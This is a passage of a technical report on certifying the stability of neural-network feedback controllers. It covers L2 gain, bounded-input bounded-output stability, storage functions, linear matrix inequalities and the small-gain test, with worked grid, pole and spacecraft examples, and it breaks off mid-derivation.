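# Stability certificates for learned controllers: L2 gain and bounded-input bounded-output analysis

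## A learned policy inside a feedback loop

A stability certificate for a learned controller is a mathematical proof about a physical system steered by a trained neural network. It shows that the effects of a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sudden demand for electricity, stay within limits as they travel around the loop between the network and the system. Control engineers have had such proofs for conventional controllers since the 1960s. Neural networks are harder to cover because their formulas are complicated and because the usual training method, reinforcement learning, improves a controller by trial and error against a score that may be unrelated to stability. One widely used kind of certificate sets an upper limit on the L2 gain, which measures how much the loop can amplify the energy of a disturbance.

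### A generator and its controller

Frequency control in a power grid is one example. Each large generator has a heavy rotor that turns in step with the others, and the rotors' speed sets the frequency of the current. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the rotors slow and the frequency falls below its nominal 50 or 60 hertz. A controller measures the deviation and adjusts the power supplied to correct it. The conventional rule, droop control, makes the correction proportional to the deviation. A neural network can replace this proportional rule with almost any function of the deviation.

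In control theory, the *plant* is the system being controlled, here the grid. Its *state* is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future behavior. For the grid, these are the angle and speed of every rotor. The *observation* is the part of the state that the controller receives, often only the frequency at its own generator. The *policy* is the learned map from observations to actions, which here are changes in power. The *closed loop* is the system formed by connecting the plant and policy so that each one's output is the other's input.

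Training needs a *reward*, a number that scores each moment of operation. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, used a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed: the largest frequency deviation at each generator plus a small multiple of the average squared control action. Reinforcement learning more commonly adds up rewards over time and adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return,

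$$\eta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\rho^{t}\,r(x_t,u_t)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for state $x_t$ and action $u_t$, and the discount factor $\rho$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, trained neural networks to support the frequency of a small diesel-and-wind grid by drawing on the kinetic energy of its wind turbines. The networks learn by imitating a precomputed optimal controller instead of by trial and error, but using them in a feedback loop raises the same stability problem.

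### Why a high return does not settle stability

A good score is not enough to show that a learned controller is stable, even though one would expect an unstable controller to produce wild trajectories and therefore score poorly.

Cui, Jiang and Zhang checked this reasoning on a standard ten-generator model of the New England grid. They trained a network that could represent only functions that increase with the frequency deviation and pass through zero, a shape for which they had proved local stability. They also trained a network without this restriction. The training loss converged for both. In simulation, the restricted network brought the grid to rest, while the unrestricted network made it unstable, with very large oscillations. Cui and colleagues attribute the instability to limited training data. Each batch contained 800 random starting states and followed each for two simulated seconds,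 so the loss did not measure behavior from other starting states or at later times. Their simulations also used a more detailed generator model than their training did, and that mismatch may have caused some of the instability.

Better optimization would not remove the problem, because even an exactly optimal policy can make a plant unstable. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies linear plants with quadratic costs, for which the best policy has an exact formula. In one example, a two-state plant returns to rest without control, but the optimal policy makes it unstable for every discount factor between 0.02 and 0.12. If the state triples at every step and $\rho=0.1$, each term in the sum above grows ninefold from the squared state and shrinks tenfold from the discount, so the total cost stays finite. A policy can therefore let the state grow exponentially later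 in exchange for a lower cost now.

For plants of this class, the loop is stable once the discount factor is close enough to 1, though how close depends on the plant. Discount factors in practice are usually near 0.99, so the example is a warning about the principle more than about typical settings. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) shows that in continuous time, too, no solution of the optimality equation gives a stable loop if the discounting is too fast.

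Policies trained with ordinary settings can also respond badly to small disturbances. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three leading algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated control tasks, and all three scored well. On the four tasks with a two-legged walker or a running "cheetah", all three produced chaotic closed loops, in which trajectories from almost identical starts separate exponentially. In one walking run, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after about 50 steps. On simpler tasks such as balancing a pole, SAC and TD3 gave stable loops. The scores were therefore a poor guide to how the loops respond to small disturbances, but the experiment does not show signals growing without limit, because chaotic trajectories remain inside a confined region.

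More test runs help only up to a point. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) notes that training uses finitely many samples, while stability has to hold over a continuous domain. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) uses finitely many trajectories of finite length to derive a weaker guarantee, a bound on the probability that the loop is stable. A deterministic guarantee requires reasoning from equations.

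### The loop in equations

Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, write the loop in a form that fits the grid and many other plants:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + g_t(x),\qquad y = Cx,\qquad u = \pi_t(y) + e.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $\dot x$ its rate of change, $y$ the observation and $u$ the control signal that reaches the plant. For generator $i$, with rotor angle $\theta_i$, the physics is the swing equation,

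$$m_i\ddot\theta_i + d_i\dot\theta_i = p_i - \sum_j b_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j),$$

where $m_i$ is inertia, $d_i$ damping, $p_i$ the turbine power that the policy sets, and $b_{ij}$ the strength of the line between generators $i$ and $j$.

The **linear part**, $Ax+Bu$, comes from replacing the sine with its argument, which it nearly equals for small angles. The coefficients of the resulting linear equation go into the matrices $A$ and $B$. Jin and Lavaei require every eigenvalue of $A$ to have a negative real part, so that the linear part settles by itself when $u=0$. The grid alone narrowly fails this condition because turning all the rotors by the same angle changes no power flow, so nothing pulls the common angle back. Jin and Lavaei therefore assume that a simple stabilizing controller is already in place and count it as part of the plant. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement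 Learning and Robust Control Theory*, used a similar arrangement, in which a learning network adds its signal to a conventional controller's. An operator can then switch the network off and still have a working system.

The **nonlinear remainder**, $g_t(x)$, is whatever the linear part leaves out, and the subscript $t$ allows it to change with time. On the grid it consists of terms proportional to $(\theta_i-\theta_j)-\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)$. That difference is less than 0.0002 when the angles are 0.1 radian apart and about 0.18 when they are 60 degrees apart. A certificate does not need the exact formula. Jin and Lavaei limit the angle differences to 60 degrees and use only the fact that the slope of the remainder then lies between 0 and 0.5.

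**The observation matrix, $C$.** Zeros in $C$ hide parts of the state from the policy, such as the frequencies of distant generators.

**The policy, $\pi_t$.** Classical robust control theory deals with linear components that do not change with time. Anderson, Young and colleagues explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability* why a network in training meets neither condition. It is nonlinear because of its activation functions, the fixed curves it applies between layers. For example, the commonly used tanh flattens out for large inputs, so doubling the observation does not double the action. The network is also time-varying because training changes its weights, so the same observation can produce different actions at different times. Kretchmar therefore distinguishes static stability, with the weights fixed, from dynamic stability, with the weights still changing.

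A learner has to try actions that its current policy would not choose, so during training the algorithm adds random **exploration noise**, $e$, to the policy's output. Jin and Lavaei treat this noise as an input from outside the loop. Its spread shrinks as training proceeds and is zero at deployment. They also assume that its total energy is finite. The energy of noise with constant spread grows in proportion to its duration, so this assumption requires the exploration to stop or fade fast enough.

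After training, $e$ can represent other signals, such as an actuator error, which adds directly to $u$. In the swing equation, it can also represent a brief change in load, because load and turbine power are additive terms in the same equation. Other plants need a separate disturbance term. In the microgrid model of Kamal and colleagues, the load acts only on the diesel generator, while the control signal also acts on the wind turbine's rotor, so the disturbance has its own matrix.

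### Gain, storage functions and matrix inequalities

The loop can be analyzed if its components are causal, the loop is well-posed, and the policy has a finite Lipschitz constant. A component is *causal* if its output at any time depends only on inputs up to that time. The loop is *well-posed* if, for every starting state and every outside input, its equations have exactly one solution and that solution depends causally on the input. Well-posedness can fail when two components respond to each other instantly. For example, $y=u$ and $u=y+e$ force $e=0$, so no solution exists for any other input. The *Lipschitz constant* of a policy $\pi$ is the smallest number $\ell$ such that $|\pi(y)-\pi(z)|\le \ell\,|y-z|$ for all observations $y$ and $z$. It limits how much the action can change when the observation changes.

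The *L2 norm* of a signal is the square root of its energy:

$$\|y\|_2=\Big(\int_0^\infty |y(t)|^2\,dt\Big)^{1/2}.$$

In discrete time, a sum replaces the integral. The norm is finite for a pulse that dies away quickly enough, but not for a load that comes on and stays on. This is one reason for the separate notion of bounded-input bounded-output stability, which requires inputs of limited size at every moment to produce outputs of limited size.

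Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, define the gain with care for the starting state. With $e$ as the input, a loop has finite L2 gain if some number $\gamma$ and some nonnegative function $\beta$ satisfy

$$\|y\|_2\le \gamma\,\|e\|_2+\beta(x(0))$$

for every finite-energy input and every starting state. Any such $\gamma$ is an *L2 bound*, and the *L2 gain* is the greatest lower limit of these bounds. The term $\beta(x(0))$ is necessary because a loop that starts away from equilibrium produces output even when $e=0$. Jin and Lavaei leave the term out of their inequality, which therefore applies as written to a loop that starts at rest.

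A loop with a single state is enough to show how one proves a bound. Let the plant be $\dot x=-x+u$ with $y=x$, and let the policy be $u=0.5\,y+e$, so that it pushes the state away from zero at half the rate at which the plant pulls it back. The closed loop is $\dot x=-0.5\,x+e$. Now look for a *storage function*, a nonnegative function $V$ of the state that rises no faster than the inputs and outputs allow:

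$$\dot V\le\gamma^2e^2-y^2.$$

Try $V=p\,x^2$ with an unknown $p\ge 0$. Substituting the loop equation turns the requirement into $(1-p)x^2+2p\,xe-\gamma^2e^2\le 0$ for all $x$ and $e$, or in matrix form

$$\begin{bmatrix}1-p & p\\ p & -\gamma^2\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0,$$

where the symbol $\preceq 0$ means that the quadratic expression is never positive. This is a *linear matrix inequality* (LMI), a condition on the sign of a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, here $p$ and $\gamma^2$. Minimizing $\gamma^2$ subject to it is a *semidefinite program* (SDP), a convex optimization problem with LMI constraints that standard software can solve. The answer is $p=2$ and $\gamma=2$. Integrating the storage inequality over time then gives

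$$\|y\|_2\le 2\,\|e\|_2+\sqrt2\,|x(0)|,$$

and the initial-state term has appeared on its own, from the value of $V$ at the start. If the policy were $u=y+e$ instead, the closed loop would be $\dot x=e$. It would accumulate every disturbance, and no finite $\gamma$ would work.

For larger plants, the function is $V(x)=x^\top Px$, with an unknown symmetric matrix $P$ in place of $p$. Ten generators have twenty states, so $P$ has 210 independent entries. Kamal and colleagues also use a quadratic function of this form in their training condition, but they require the function to decrease at every step and leave the load disturbance out of the inequality. Their condition proves a return to equilibrium in their model but does not bound how much the system amplifies the disturbance.

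### What a certificate takes in and what it returns

The inputs to an L2 certificate are the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, a bound on the remainder $g_t$, and some description of the policy. Jin and Lavaei describe the policy only by upper and lower limits on its partial derivatives, so they don't need the weights. Other methods use the trained weights. The solver searches for a matrix $P$ and a number $\gamma$, often by fixing $\gamma$, testing whether the LMI has a solution, and raising $\gamma$ if it has none.

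If the search succeeds, it returns a storage function, defined by $P$, and an L2 gain bound $\gamma$. Anyone can check the pair by substituting it into the inequality and computing eigenvalues, without trusting the solver or the training run. The guarantee covers every loop that fits the stated bounds. On the grid, it holds only while the angle differences stay within 60 degrees.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) uses a linear matrix inequality (LMI) as an acceptance test. After training, one fixes the controller's matrices and checks whether the LMI has a solution. If it does, the controller passes, regardless of which optimizer produced it. Otherwise, training can resume with a penalty on the size of the violation.

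A failed search does not prove that the loop is unstable. In a two-state example by de Brusse and colleagues, the optimal loop is stable for every discount factor above 0.12. An earlier sufficient test, which uses the optimal cost as its storage function, certifies stability only for factors of 0.97 and above, while their improved sufficient test does so from 0.30. Although such a test never certifies an unstable loop, it misses many stable ones, a shortfall that control theorists call *conservatism*.

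## What finite L2 gain and bounded-input bounded-output stability each guarantee

An L2 bound limits the total energy of a loop's response over all time. Energy is sometimes the wrong quantity to limit, because protective relays disconnect a generator when the frequency leaves a permitted band, and a short excursion can trip them even if it carries little energy. Bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stability concerns the largest value a signal reaches. For the linear systems in this report, the two properties hold or fail together but give different bounds. In nonlinear loops, including almost every loop with a neural network, one can hold without the other.

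### Peak gain

From here on, $w$ stands for the outside input, because the formulas below need $e$ for the exponential function. The *peak* of a signal is its largest magnitude, $\|w\|_\infty=\sup_{t\ge 0}|w(t)|$. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call a system BIBO stable if some constant $C$ satisfies

$$\|y\|_\infty\le C\,\|w\|_\infty$$

for every input. The smallest such $C$ is the *peak gain*.

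Other authors use weaker definitions. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) allow any gain function of the input's size in place of a constant factor, so a component that squares its input passes their test but fails the one above. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, lecture notes that follow Hassan Khalil's textbook, also allows a constant *bias* on the right-hand side, for systems whose output is not zero when their input is. The term "BIBO stable" is also used inconsistently; lecture slides from KTH (2010), the Swedish technical university, for example, define it as having a finite L2 gain.

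For a linear system that does not change with time, the peak gain has a formula. Let $h(t)$ be the impulse response, which is the output that follows a very short input pulse of unit area. If the system starts at rest, its output is

$$y(t)=\int_0^t h(\tau)\,w(t-\tau)\,d\tau .$$

If $|w|$ never exceeds $d$, then $|y|$ never exceeds $d\int_0^\infty|h(\tau)|\,d\tau$. The output can get arbitrarily close to this bound at a large enough time $t$ if $w(t-\tau)$ equals $d$ where $h(\tau)$ is positive and $-d$ where it is negative, because every contribution to the integral for $y(t)$ then has the same sign. The peak gain is therefore $\int_0^\infty|h|\,dt$, and the system is BIBO stable exactly when this integral is finite.

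The one-state loop from the previous section, $\dot x=-0.5x+w$, has $h(t)=e^{-0.5t}$, and its peak gain and L2 gain are both 2. They are equal because $h$ never changes sign, so a constant input attains the peak gain and a very slowly decaying one nearly attains the L2 gain.

An integrator, $\dot y=w$, has neither bounded-input bounded-output stability nor finite L2 gain. Its impulse response stays at 1 forever, so the integral of that response diverges, and a constant nonzero input produces an output that grows without limit. A one-second input pulse of height 1 has finite energy, but the output stays at 1 afterwards and accumulates infinite energy. A finite simulation cannot expose this failure by itself, because over a run of $T$ seconds an integrator amplifies the L2 norm by at most $2T/\pi$. This bound is about 6.4 for a ten-second run, which could be mistaken for a finite L2 gain, but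 it grows in proportion to $T$.

### Two gains for one generator

The two numbers separate when a system oscillates. Take one generator that a line connects to a much larger grid, with inertia 1, damping 0.2 and line strength 1. For small angles, the swing equation from disturbance $w$ to rotor angle $y$ becomes $\ddot y+0.2\,\dot y+y=w$, with transfer function

$$G(s)=\frac{1}{s^2+0.2s+1}.$$

A sinusoidal input of frequency $\omega$ produces, in the long run, a sinusoidal output scaled by

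$$|G(j\omega)|=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\omega^2)^2+0.04\,\omega^2}}.$$

This factor is largest at $\omega\approx0.99$, where it equals 5.03, which is also the L2 gain. By Parseval's theorem, a signal's energy is an integral over its frequencies. The system multiplies the energy at each frequency by $|G(j\omega)|^2$, so the total energy can grow by at most the largest value of $|G(j\omega)|^2$. Frazzoli (2011), in *Dynamic Systems and Control*, shows that no smaller bound holds, because the energy gain for a sinusoid at the worst frequency comes arbitrarily close to this one if the sinusoid fades slowly enough.

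The impulse response is $h(t)=e^{-0.1t}\sin(\omega_d t)/\omega_d$ with $\omega_d=\sqrt{0.99}$. Integrating its absolute value one half-cycle at a time gives a geometric series, whose sum is

$$\int_0^\infty|h|\,dt=\coth\!\Big(\frac{0.1\,\pi}{2\,\omega_d}\Big)\approx 6.39 .$$

So the peak gain is about 27 percent larger than the L2 gain. The worst input is a square wave that reverses in time with the oscillation. A square wave of height 1 contains a sinusoid of height $4/\pi\approx1.27$, and the resonance responds mostly to that sinusoid. The table gives the response from rest to three disturbances that never exceed 1. The root-mean-square (RMS) value is the square root of the average squared output over a long time.

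| Disturbance | Largest output | Long-run RMS output |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Sinusoid of height 1 at 0.99 rad/s | 5.03 | 3.55 |
| Square wave of height 1, reversing every 3.16 s | 6.39 | 4.52 |

The square wave pushes the output above 5.03, so the L2 gain is not a bound on the largest angle.

For finite-dimensional linear systems, the two stability notions are equivalent. Dahleh and colleagues show that each holds exactly when all the poles of the transfer function have negative real parts. With one input and one output, the L2 gain never exceeds the peak gain. Boyd and Doyle (1987) prove in *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* that the peak gain is at most $2n+1$ times the L2 gain for a system with $n$ states. The same bound holds in continuous time. For the generator, this bound allows a peak gain of up to 25, while the true value is 6.39.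 For a linearized ten-generator grid with twenty states, the factor is 41, which is too loose to replace a direct calculation.

Direct calculation is practical for linear systems. *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (1992) bounds the part of the impulse response that a finite sum leaves out, so one can compute the peak gain to any accuracy. There are also LMI tests, which matter more for learned controllers because one can extend them to nonlinear components. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) gives one in which a function $V=x^\top Px$ has to satisfy

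$$\dot V\le-\lambda V+\varepsilon|w|^2,\qquad |y|^2\le\mu\lambda V+\mu(\mu-\varepsilon)|w|^2$$

for some positive $\lambda$, $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$. If $|w|\le d$ and the system starts at rest, the left-hand inequality keeps $V$ below $\varepsilon d^2/\lambda$. Substituting this into the other gives $|y|\le\mu d$. For each fixed $\lambda$ the conditions are LMIs, so one solves them over a range of values and keeps the smallest $\mu$. For the generator, the best choice is $\lambda\approx0.1$ and the bound comes out at 7.10, about 11 percent above the true peak gain.

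An L2 certificate lacks the term $-\lambda V$. Under its storage inequality, $\dot V\le\gamma^2|w|^2-|y|^2$, $V$ can keep rising while a disturbance lasts and the output is small. The inequality still bounds the state when the disturbance has finite energy. In the one-state loop, where $V=2x^2$ and $\gamma=2$, the bound is $|x|\le\sqrt2\,\|w\|_2$ when starting from rest.

### Disturbances that never stop

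When a load stays on or sensor noise never fades, the right-hand side of the L2 inequality is infinite, so the inequality is trivially true. Applying it to signals truncated at a finite time still gives useful results.

Suppose the loop has L2 bound $\gamma$, and suppose $|w(t)|\le d$ at all times. Pick a time $T$ and replace $w$ by a signal that is identical up to $T$ and zero afterwards. Its energy is at most $d^2T$. The loop is causal, so its output up to time $T$ is the same as before. Applying the L2 inequality to the shortened input gives

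$$\Big(\int_0^T|y(t)|^2dt\Big)^{1/2}\le\gamma\,d\sqrt T+\beta(x(0)),$$

and dividing by $\sqrt T$ gives

$$\Big(\frac1T\int_0^T|y(t)|^2dt\Big)^{1/2}\le\gamma\,d+\frac{\beta(x(0))}{\sqrt T}.$$

The effect of the starting state fades, and the long-run RMS output is at most $\gamma d$. The derivation does not require linearity, and it needs only the RMS value of $w$, not its peak, to be at most $d$. So if the exploration noise in Jin and Lavaei's loop continues indefinitely with an RMS value of $d$, their kind of certificate still limits the RMS output, although the output need not settle.

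For linear systems, the RMS bound cannot be tightened in general. Pearson and Boyd (1987), in *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers*, describe the largest frequency response as the RMS gain, in contrast to the peak gain. Mirabbasi, Francis and Chen (1996), in *Input-output gains of linear periodic discrete-time systems*, prove that energy gain and RMS gain also coincide for linear systems that vary periodically.

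An RMS bound allows tall spikes if they are brief enough. Suppose a device records its input during the $k$th second, then plays the recording back during the next second, compressed into $1/k^2$ of a second and amplified $k$ times. The playback has the same energy as the recording, so the L2 gain is 1. A constant input of 1 produces spikes of height 1, 2, 3 and so on, without limit, even though the RMS output stays at 1. The device is artificial, but it is causal, linear and time-varying, and the L2 inequality alone does not rule out such spikes.

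Bounded-input bounded-output stability does not guarantee finite L2 gain either. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of a discrete-time system that repeats the first value of its input forever. Its peak gain is 1, but an input with a single nonzero sample at the start produces an output with infinite energy.

In discrete time, a finite L2 gain $\gamma$ also limits the size of the output at each step. No single sample can be larger than the L2 norm of the whole sequence, so if the system starts from rest, the output after $K$ steps of a disturbance of size $d$ is at most $\gamma d\sqrt K$. This bound grows with the length of the run, reaching $100\,\gamma d$ after 10,000 steps. A finite L2 gain gives no such bound in continuous time, because a pulse can be arbitrarily tall and still have little energy if it is narrow enough.

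### Bounded loops that do not settle

Many policies end in a tanh layer or a limiter, so their actions have a fixed maximum size. When such a policy controls a stable linear plant, the closed loop is bounded-input bounded-output stable whatever the policy's weights are, provided the definition of stability allows a bias term. This is because the plant receives only a bounded action plus a bounded disturbance, and its peak gain limits how large the output can get.

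That loop can still lack a finite L2 gain. Let the plant be $\dot x=-x+u$ and the policy $u=2\tanh(x)+w$, with $|w|\le d$. Near zero, the policy pushes the state away twice as hard as the plant pulls it back. If the state starts within $\pm(2+d)$, it stays there. But from rest at zero, even a tiny, brief disturbance sends the state toward 1.92 or $-1.92$, where it settles. No L2 bound exists, because a disturbance with almost no energy produces an output with infinite energy. Adding a bias term makes the peak inequality hold, since the permanent offset has a finite peak, but it can't make the energy inequality hold, since the offset has infinite energy.

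For such loops, knowing only that the system is BIBO stable is almost useless, and a useful certificate has to supply a number. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) compute one for a neural policy under a disturbance that stays within a limit at every step, which they model as an attack. Their baseline is a small-gain test that uses peak gains instead of L2 gains and describes the policy by a single number, the largest ratio of action size to observation size.

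Their improved method searches for a box that the observations can never leave. If every observation so far has stayed within a given box, existing verification tools for neural networks can bound the policy's actions. Summing the absolute impulse responses of the plant converts the bounds on actions and disturbance into bounds on the next observations. If these fall inside the original box, the observations can never leave it. The algorithm starts with a tiny box and enlarges it until this condition holds or the box exceeds the user's limits. For an unstable plant, it first splits off a linear part of the policy that stabilizes the plant and treats only the rest as a neural component.

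They tested this on a cart that balances a pole, after training a small network with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The disturbance was an error in the measured pole angle. The baseline could certify errors of at most 0.014 degrees. With the pole's angle limited to 0.7 degrees, the box method certified errors 5.3 times as large. The comparison favored the baseline because they estimated its gain by sampling, which can underestimate the gain but not overestimate it, so any error makes the test too easy to pass.

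In the same experiment, random testing greatly underestimated the peak gain. In units of 0.014 degrees, random errors of size 5 moved the pole by at most 5.2 over a million steps. An error sequence of the same size that switched sign to match the impulse response, as in the derivation of the peak gain, moved it by 31.4 within 2,500 steps. Random errors seldom line up with the loop's resonance for long. The certificate guarantees that errors of this size move the pole by at most 50, so the true worst case is between 31.4 and 50.

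The box method does not require a continuous policy. It also worked on a version whose output took only discrete levels, for which the loop may have no stable equilibrium. Wang, Weng and Daniel acknowledge that their theorem proves boundedness but not stability. They argue that the difference hardly matters under a persistent disturbance, since the state stays away from zero in either case. That is reasonable while the disturbance lasts, but once it stops, a loop with a suitable L2 certificate returns to rest, while the tanh loop above stays at 1.92.

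### When the state returns to equilibrium

Both gains compare inputs with outputs, and part of the state may not appear in the output. Dahleh and colleagues give a two-state example:

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=x_1+w,\qquad y=x_1-x_2 .$$

The output obeys $\dot y=-y-w$, so its L2 gain and its peak gain are both 1. The sum $s=x_1+x_2$ obeys $\dot s=s+w$ and grows exponentially. Ten seconds after a short pulse of area 0.01, $s$ is about 220 and the output has decayed to nearly zero. In a physical plant, this growth would break something without any sign of it in the certified output.

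*Detectability* rules this out by requiring that any part of the state that does not affect the output decays when the input is zero. A system can also have the opposite defect, a mode that appears in the output but that the input cannot excite. Tests that start the system at rest never excite such a mode, even if it is unstable. *Reachability*, the ability of the input to steer the state anywhere, excludes these modes. A linear system that is both reachable and detectable returns to equilibrium whenever it is input-output stable. Jin and Lavaei rely on a result of this kind when they note that, for controllable and observable linear systems, their L2 criterion is equivalent to BIBO and asymptotic stability. The definition of L2 gain that Zakwan and colleagues use makes reachability unnecessary because it requires finite output energy from every starting state.

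For nonlinear loops, the same step requires a storage function. With $w=0$, the L2 storage inequality becomes $\dot V\le-|y|^2$. If $V$ is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, it cannot keep falling forever, so the state must approach a set where the output stays zero. If the equilibrium is the only state that can produce zero output forever, the state converges to it. Schuster states the theorem for output strictly passive systems, a class with finite L2 gain, and calls the condition on the output *zero-state observability*. Convergence holds from every starting state if $V$ also grows without limit in all directions.

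Certifying the whole state as the output removes hidden modes but usually gives a larger gain. Jin and Lavaei require $A$ to be stable, so their linear plants are automatically detectable. If the observations and the noise have finite energy and the policy maps zero to zero, then the actions also have finite energy, and the state of a stable linear plant driven by such actions converges to zero.

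The reverse inference, from a quiet loop that settles to a loop that tolerates disturbances, is valid for linear systems only. Dahleh and colleagues consider $\dot x=-x+e^{xw}$. Without a disturbance, the state settles at 1. Under a constant disturbance of 1 the exponential always exceeds $x$, so the state keeps rising, and starting from 1 it becomes infinite in about half a second. *Input-to-state stability*, which the control theorist Sontag introduces as a generalization of the linear case, excludes such behavior. For a stable linear system, the state satisfies

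$$|x(t)|\le\beta(t)\,|x(0)|+\gamma_x\,\|w\|_\infty,$$

where $\beta(t)$ goes to zero and $\gamma_x$ is a constant. The nonlinear version replaces the two linear terms with nonlinear functions. It limits the state directly, so no part of it can hide, and it covers both the fading effect of the start and the lasting effect of a persistent disturbance.

### Comparing two runs of the same loop

All these definitions measure distance from zero, but a trained network usually has biases (constants added inside each layer) that keep its loop from resting there. With the policy $u=0.5y+0.1+w$, the one-state loop becomes $\dot x=-0.5x+0.1+w$, which settles at 0.2 when there is no disturbance. Its output then has infinite energy, so the loop has no L2 bound even though it is stable about 0.2. Shifting the origin to 0.2 solves the problem here. The problem is harder when an uncertain component makes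 the resting point unknown, or when no resting point exists.

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, therefore compare two runs of the same loop, with inputs $w$ and $w'$ and outputs $y$ and $y'$. The loop has an *incremental* L2 bound $\gamma$ if, for every number of steps $K$,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}|y_k-y'_k|^2\le\gamma^2\sum_{k=0}^{K}|w_k-w'_k|^2+\chi(x_0,x'_0),$$

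where $\chi$ is nonnegative and vanishes when the two runs start from the same state. Biases cancel in the differences. In the one-state loop, the difference between two runs obeys the original equation without the constant, so the incremental gain, defined in the same way for continuous time, is 2.

A bound on the incremental gain is a stronger requirement than an ordinary L2 bound. If the loop can rest at zero, comparing any run with the run at rest gives the ordinary inequality, so the incremental gain is at least as large as the ordinary gain. It can be infinite even when the ordinary gain is small. For example, the function $y=w\sin w$ never amplifies its input, but its slope is unbounded, so two large, nearly equal inputs can produce very different outputs.

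The LMI condition that Wang, Seiler and colleagues use to prove an incremental bound also proves *incremental convergence*, meaning that without disturbances, runs from any two starting states approach each other. This rules out the chaotic motion that Young and Pugeault found in simulated walkers, which a limit on peak output would still allow.

Trajectories that approach each other need not approach a fixed point. Wang, Seiler and colleagues construct a loop with a time-varying component that passes their test, but its trajectories never settle at a fixed point. If trajectories approach each other and one of them does settle, all the others converge to the same point.

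They computed incremental bounds for a simulated spacecraft docking with another. A conventional linear controller and a neural network steered it together, and the strength of each thruster could be off by up to 5 percent. The network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and biases in every layer. The most detailed test, an LMI that includes every layer of the network, gave a bound of 1.15 from thrust disturbances to the spacecraft's position and velocity. An approximation that takes less computation gave 1.23, and a small-gain test that describes the network only by its Lipschitz constant gave 1.79. The bound of 1.15 means that if two runs start from the same state and their disturbances differ by 0.1 in L2 norm, their trajectories differ by at most 0.115 in the model's units.

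## The small-gain test for a neural policy

The small-gain test is the simplest way to obtain an L2 bound for a loop that contains a neural network. It uses an upper limit on the plant's L2 gain and another on the policy's. If the product of these limits is below 1, the closed loop has a finite L2 gain. In the spacecraft example, this test gave the loosest of the three bounds because it uses no other information about the network or the plant. Engineers still use it because it works for networks too large for more detailed analysis and because they can enforce its condition during training.

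### The theorem and its proof

Let $g_G$ be an L2 bound for the plant, from the control signal $u$ to the observation $y$, and let $g_\pi$ be an L2 bound for the policy. The loop is $u=\pi(y)+w$, where the disturbance $w$ adds to the control signal. Write $\|y\|_T$ for the L2 norm of $y$ up to time $T$, and $\beta$ for the plant's initial-state term. Both components are causal, so their bounds also hold for signals cut off at $T$:

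$$\|y\|_T\le g_G\|u\|_T+\beta\le g_G\big(g_\pi\|y\|_T+\|w\|_T\big)+\beta .$$

Moving the term with $\|y\|_T$ to the left gives $(1-g_Gg_\pi)\|y\|_T\le g_G\|w\|_T+\beta$. If $g_Gg_\pi<1$, one can divide by the bracket and let $T$ grow, which gives

$$\|y\|_2\le\frac{g_G}{1-g_Gg_\pi}\,\|w\|_2+\frac{\beta}{1-g_Gg_\pi}.$$

The proof uses a finite $T$ because it subtracts a quantity from both sides, which is valid only if that quantity is finite. It can't assume that $y$ has finite energy over all time, because that is the conclusion. It assumes only that the loop is well-posed, with finite energy up to any finite time.

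The bound is the sum of a geometric series. The plant amplifies the disturbance by at most $g_G$, and each further trip around the loop multiplies the result by at most $g_Gg_\pi$. The sum is never smaller than $g_G$, so a small-gain certificate can't show that a policy makes the plant less sensitive to disturbances, even when the policy does.

The one-state plant $\dot x=-x+u$ with $y=x$ has an L2 gain of 1. Three linear policies show what the test misses:

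| Policy | Closed loop | True L2 gain | Small-gain bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u=0.5y+w$ | $\dot x=-0.5x+w$ | 2 | 2 |
| $u=-0.5y+w$ | $\dot x=-1.5x+w$ | 0.67 | 2 |
| $u=-5y+w$ | $\dot x=-6x+w$ | 0.17 | none |

The bound is exact when the policy pushes the state away from zero, but three times too large when the policy pushes equally hard toward zero, because the calculation ignores the sign of the response. As a result, the test rejects the policy that suppresses disturbances best. For a linear plant, no test that uses only the two gains can certify stability when their product is 1 or more, because some component with the same gain as the policy would make the loop unstable.

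### From layer weights to a gain

Suppose a policy's action depends only on the current observation and $\pi(0)=0$. If the policy has Lipschitz constant $\ell$, then $|\pi(y)|\le\ell|y|$ at every time step. Squaring both sides and summing over time shows that the policy's L2 gain is at most $\ell$.

The cheapest bound on $\ell$ comes from the *spectral norm* of each weight matrix, $\sigma(W)$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, apply it to networks without biases. With two hidden layers, such a policy has the form $\pi(y)=W_3\,\phi(W_2\,\phi(W_1y))$, where $\phi$ is the activation function. The common choices tanh and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) pass through the origin and have slopes between 0 and 1, so they never lengthen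 a vector. Therefore

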